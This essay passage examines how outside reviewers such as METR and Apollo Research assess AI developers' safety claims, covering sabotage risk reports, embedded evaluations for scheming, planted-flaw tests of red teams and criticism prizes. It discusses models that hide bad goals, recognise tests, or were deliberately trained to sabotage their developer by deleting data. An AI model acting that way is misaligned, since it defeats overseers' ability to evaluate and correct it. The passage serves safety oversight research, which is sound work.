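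METR was more critical of the report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and raised two major objections. It objected that Anthropic had relied on staged tests without examining closely enough whether the model recognised them as tests, and that the company had offered little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities, mainly a small survey of its own staff. METR said it was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests.

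Private correspondence settled some smaller disputes and raised new doubts. Anthropic told METR that an experiment on covert sabotage had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments contained unnoticed mistakes. METR also said it was more confident in its conclusion because people had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence, but METR had it only because Anthropic released the model before METR finished the review.

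METR objected to staff surveys again when it reviewed Anthropic's next report, citing its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to them (METR 2026). It also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. By November the dispute was about whether AI had already doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the company's private report.

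These reviews led to corrections and clearer disagreements, but none is known to have stopped or delayed a release. The models may have been low-risk, in which case good reviewers should have agreed. But reviewers can also depend too much on the developer's account. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the company's internal report. Reviewers in that position can spot a weak argument but will often miss evidence that the company overlooked.

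Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several ways its assessment of misalignment could be wrong, including that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes. This list is a useful start on a case against the assessment, although the company wrote it. The report also contains a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Claude may catch errors that tired human readers miss, but if the company's models were hiding bad intentions, a review by one of them would be the least trustworthy part of the report.

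### Claims that a critic could disprove

In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (September 2026), the evaluator Apollo Research proposed that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators working inside the company try to verify or falsify them and report publicly. The proposal concerns scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer in pursuit of goals nobody intended.

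Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never tried to do so while the company was using it internally.
4. People would notice if the model reasoned about doing so.

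An outsider who tests only the finished model can't check most of these. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in its proposal for embedded evaluators because it wants to do this work. Its current pilot at OpenAI examines the same four areas.

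Some of these claims are much easier to disprove than to confirm. A single clear attempt at subversion would disprove the third. But if evaluators check 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and find no attempts, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about one in 1,000, provided they would recognise an attempt when they saw one. If the company had run ten million sessions, there could still have been nearly 10,000 attempts.

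Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature. She argues that companies don't usually make structured claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. A model might do well on a test of good behaviour because its training taught it to pass such tests.

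Anthropic's August report partly addresses her point, because it sets out its argument as numbered claims. But in many of them Anthropic says only that something is "unlikely" or "somewhat likely". METR had made a similar complaint about the Opus 4.6 report, in which Anthropic never said how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would contradict its conclusion. Without such a limit, the company can accept every bad example a critic finds and still keep its claim. Apollo's proposal would work best if developers had to state those limits before the evaluators started looking.

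### Counting the flaws that critics miss

If a review finds nothing wrong, the claim may be sound or the reviewers may be poor at finding flaws. An organisation can test the reviewers by planting known flaws and counting how many they catch. For example, someone outside the red team might change a figure in a safety report, leave out a failed test or overstate what an experiment showed. That person would keep a sealed list of the changes and reverse them before anyone relied on the report.

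Suppose she plants 20 flaws, and the red team finds 12 of them along with nine real ones. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the team catches about 12/20 = 60% of both, so the report originally contained about

9 / 0.6 = 15 real flaws,

of which the team missed six. This estimate is rough. With only 20 planted flaws, the team's true detection rate could easily be anywhere from 39% to 78%, which would mean that it had missed between about three and 14 real ones. Real flaws may also be harder to find, because the people who made them didn't notice them. The organisation should count false alarms as well, or a team could score perfectly by objecting to every sentence.

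Ordinary reviewers do badly at finding planted errors. In a 2008 study, Sara Schroter and colleagues sent papers, each containing nine major planted errors, to about 600 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. On average, the reviewers found between two and three of the nine in the first paper, and short training helped only slightly.

Planted flaws could also reveal a bias. Half of them might make a model look safer than it is, and the other half more dangerous. A team that found nine of the ten reassuring errors but only four of the ten alarming ones would seem to be looking harder for the reassuring kind. With so few flaws, the difference could conceivably be luck, so the organisation should repeat the test. A panel like Pipes's might have caught most of the errors that understated the Soviet threat and missed those that exaggerated it.

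In a blind exercise described in 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data found the goal, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, didn't. This is good evidence that access helps critics. METR thought it was only weak evidence about whether Anthropic would catch subtler problems, because the model's odd behaviour was common, easy to trigger and surprising.

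Anthropic has since trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data, to test whether its pre-release checks would reveal them. The sabotage was overt, so these models were easier to spot than one that hides its intentions. A harder test would mix normal models with models that have rare, well-concealed faults, without telling the auditors how many of each there were.

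### Prizes for criticism

In 2022 the charity evaluator GiveWell held a contest that paid outsiders for finding mistakes in its estimates of how much good charities do per dollar. Before the contest, the Happier Lives Institute, a research group, had pointed out that GiveWell assumed the income gains from treating children for parasitic worms would last for decades without shrinking, although the data suggested some decline. GiveWell estimated that correcting this would lower the value of deworming by 10% to 30%, and paid the institute $20,000. The contest's top prizes went to one critique of how GiveWell handles uncertainty and another of its estimates for water treatment. GiveWell said the winners had raised problems it planned to work on.

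In 2023, Open Philanthropy held a contest with $225,000 in prizes for essays on how likely artificial general intelligence was by 2043, and how likely an existential catastrophe was if such AI arrived by 2070. A panel of its staff judged the entries mainly by how much they informed the panel's thinking. An essay could do this by changing a judge's estimate, clarifying a concept, or identifying a crux.

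Most of the six winning essays gave reasons to expect less danger or slower progress. One of the two top prizes went to economists who argued that low interest rates showed investors did not expect transformative AI soon. The other went to an essay criticizing a popular argument that AI's abilities would suddenly outrun its alignment. The foundation therefore paid for criticism of views many of its grantees held, which is evidence against the suspicion that it rewarded only agreement.

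Open Philanthropy appears not to have published the judges' probabilities before and after reading the essays, so outsiders can't tell whether the contest changed the organization's views. GiveWell's critics had an easier task because GiveWell publishes its calculations, so they could point to an assumption and work out how correcting it would change the result. Someone disputing an estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe often has no such calculation to correct.

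Sponsors of future contests could publish each judge's estimate and main reasons beforehand, then publish the revised estimates with the results. They should not base prizes on how much an essay changes the judges' minds, since that would reward persuasive exaggeration. It would be better for outsiders with different views to choose the winners and for the sponsor to answer each winning essay in writing. The sponsor could still refuse to change its mind, but it would have to explain why.
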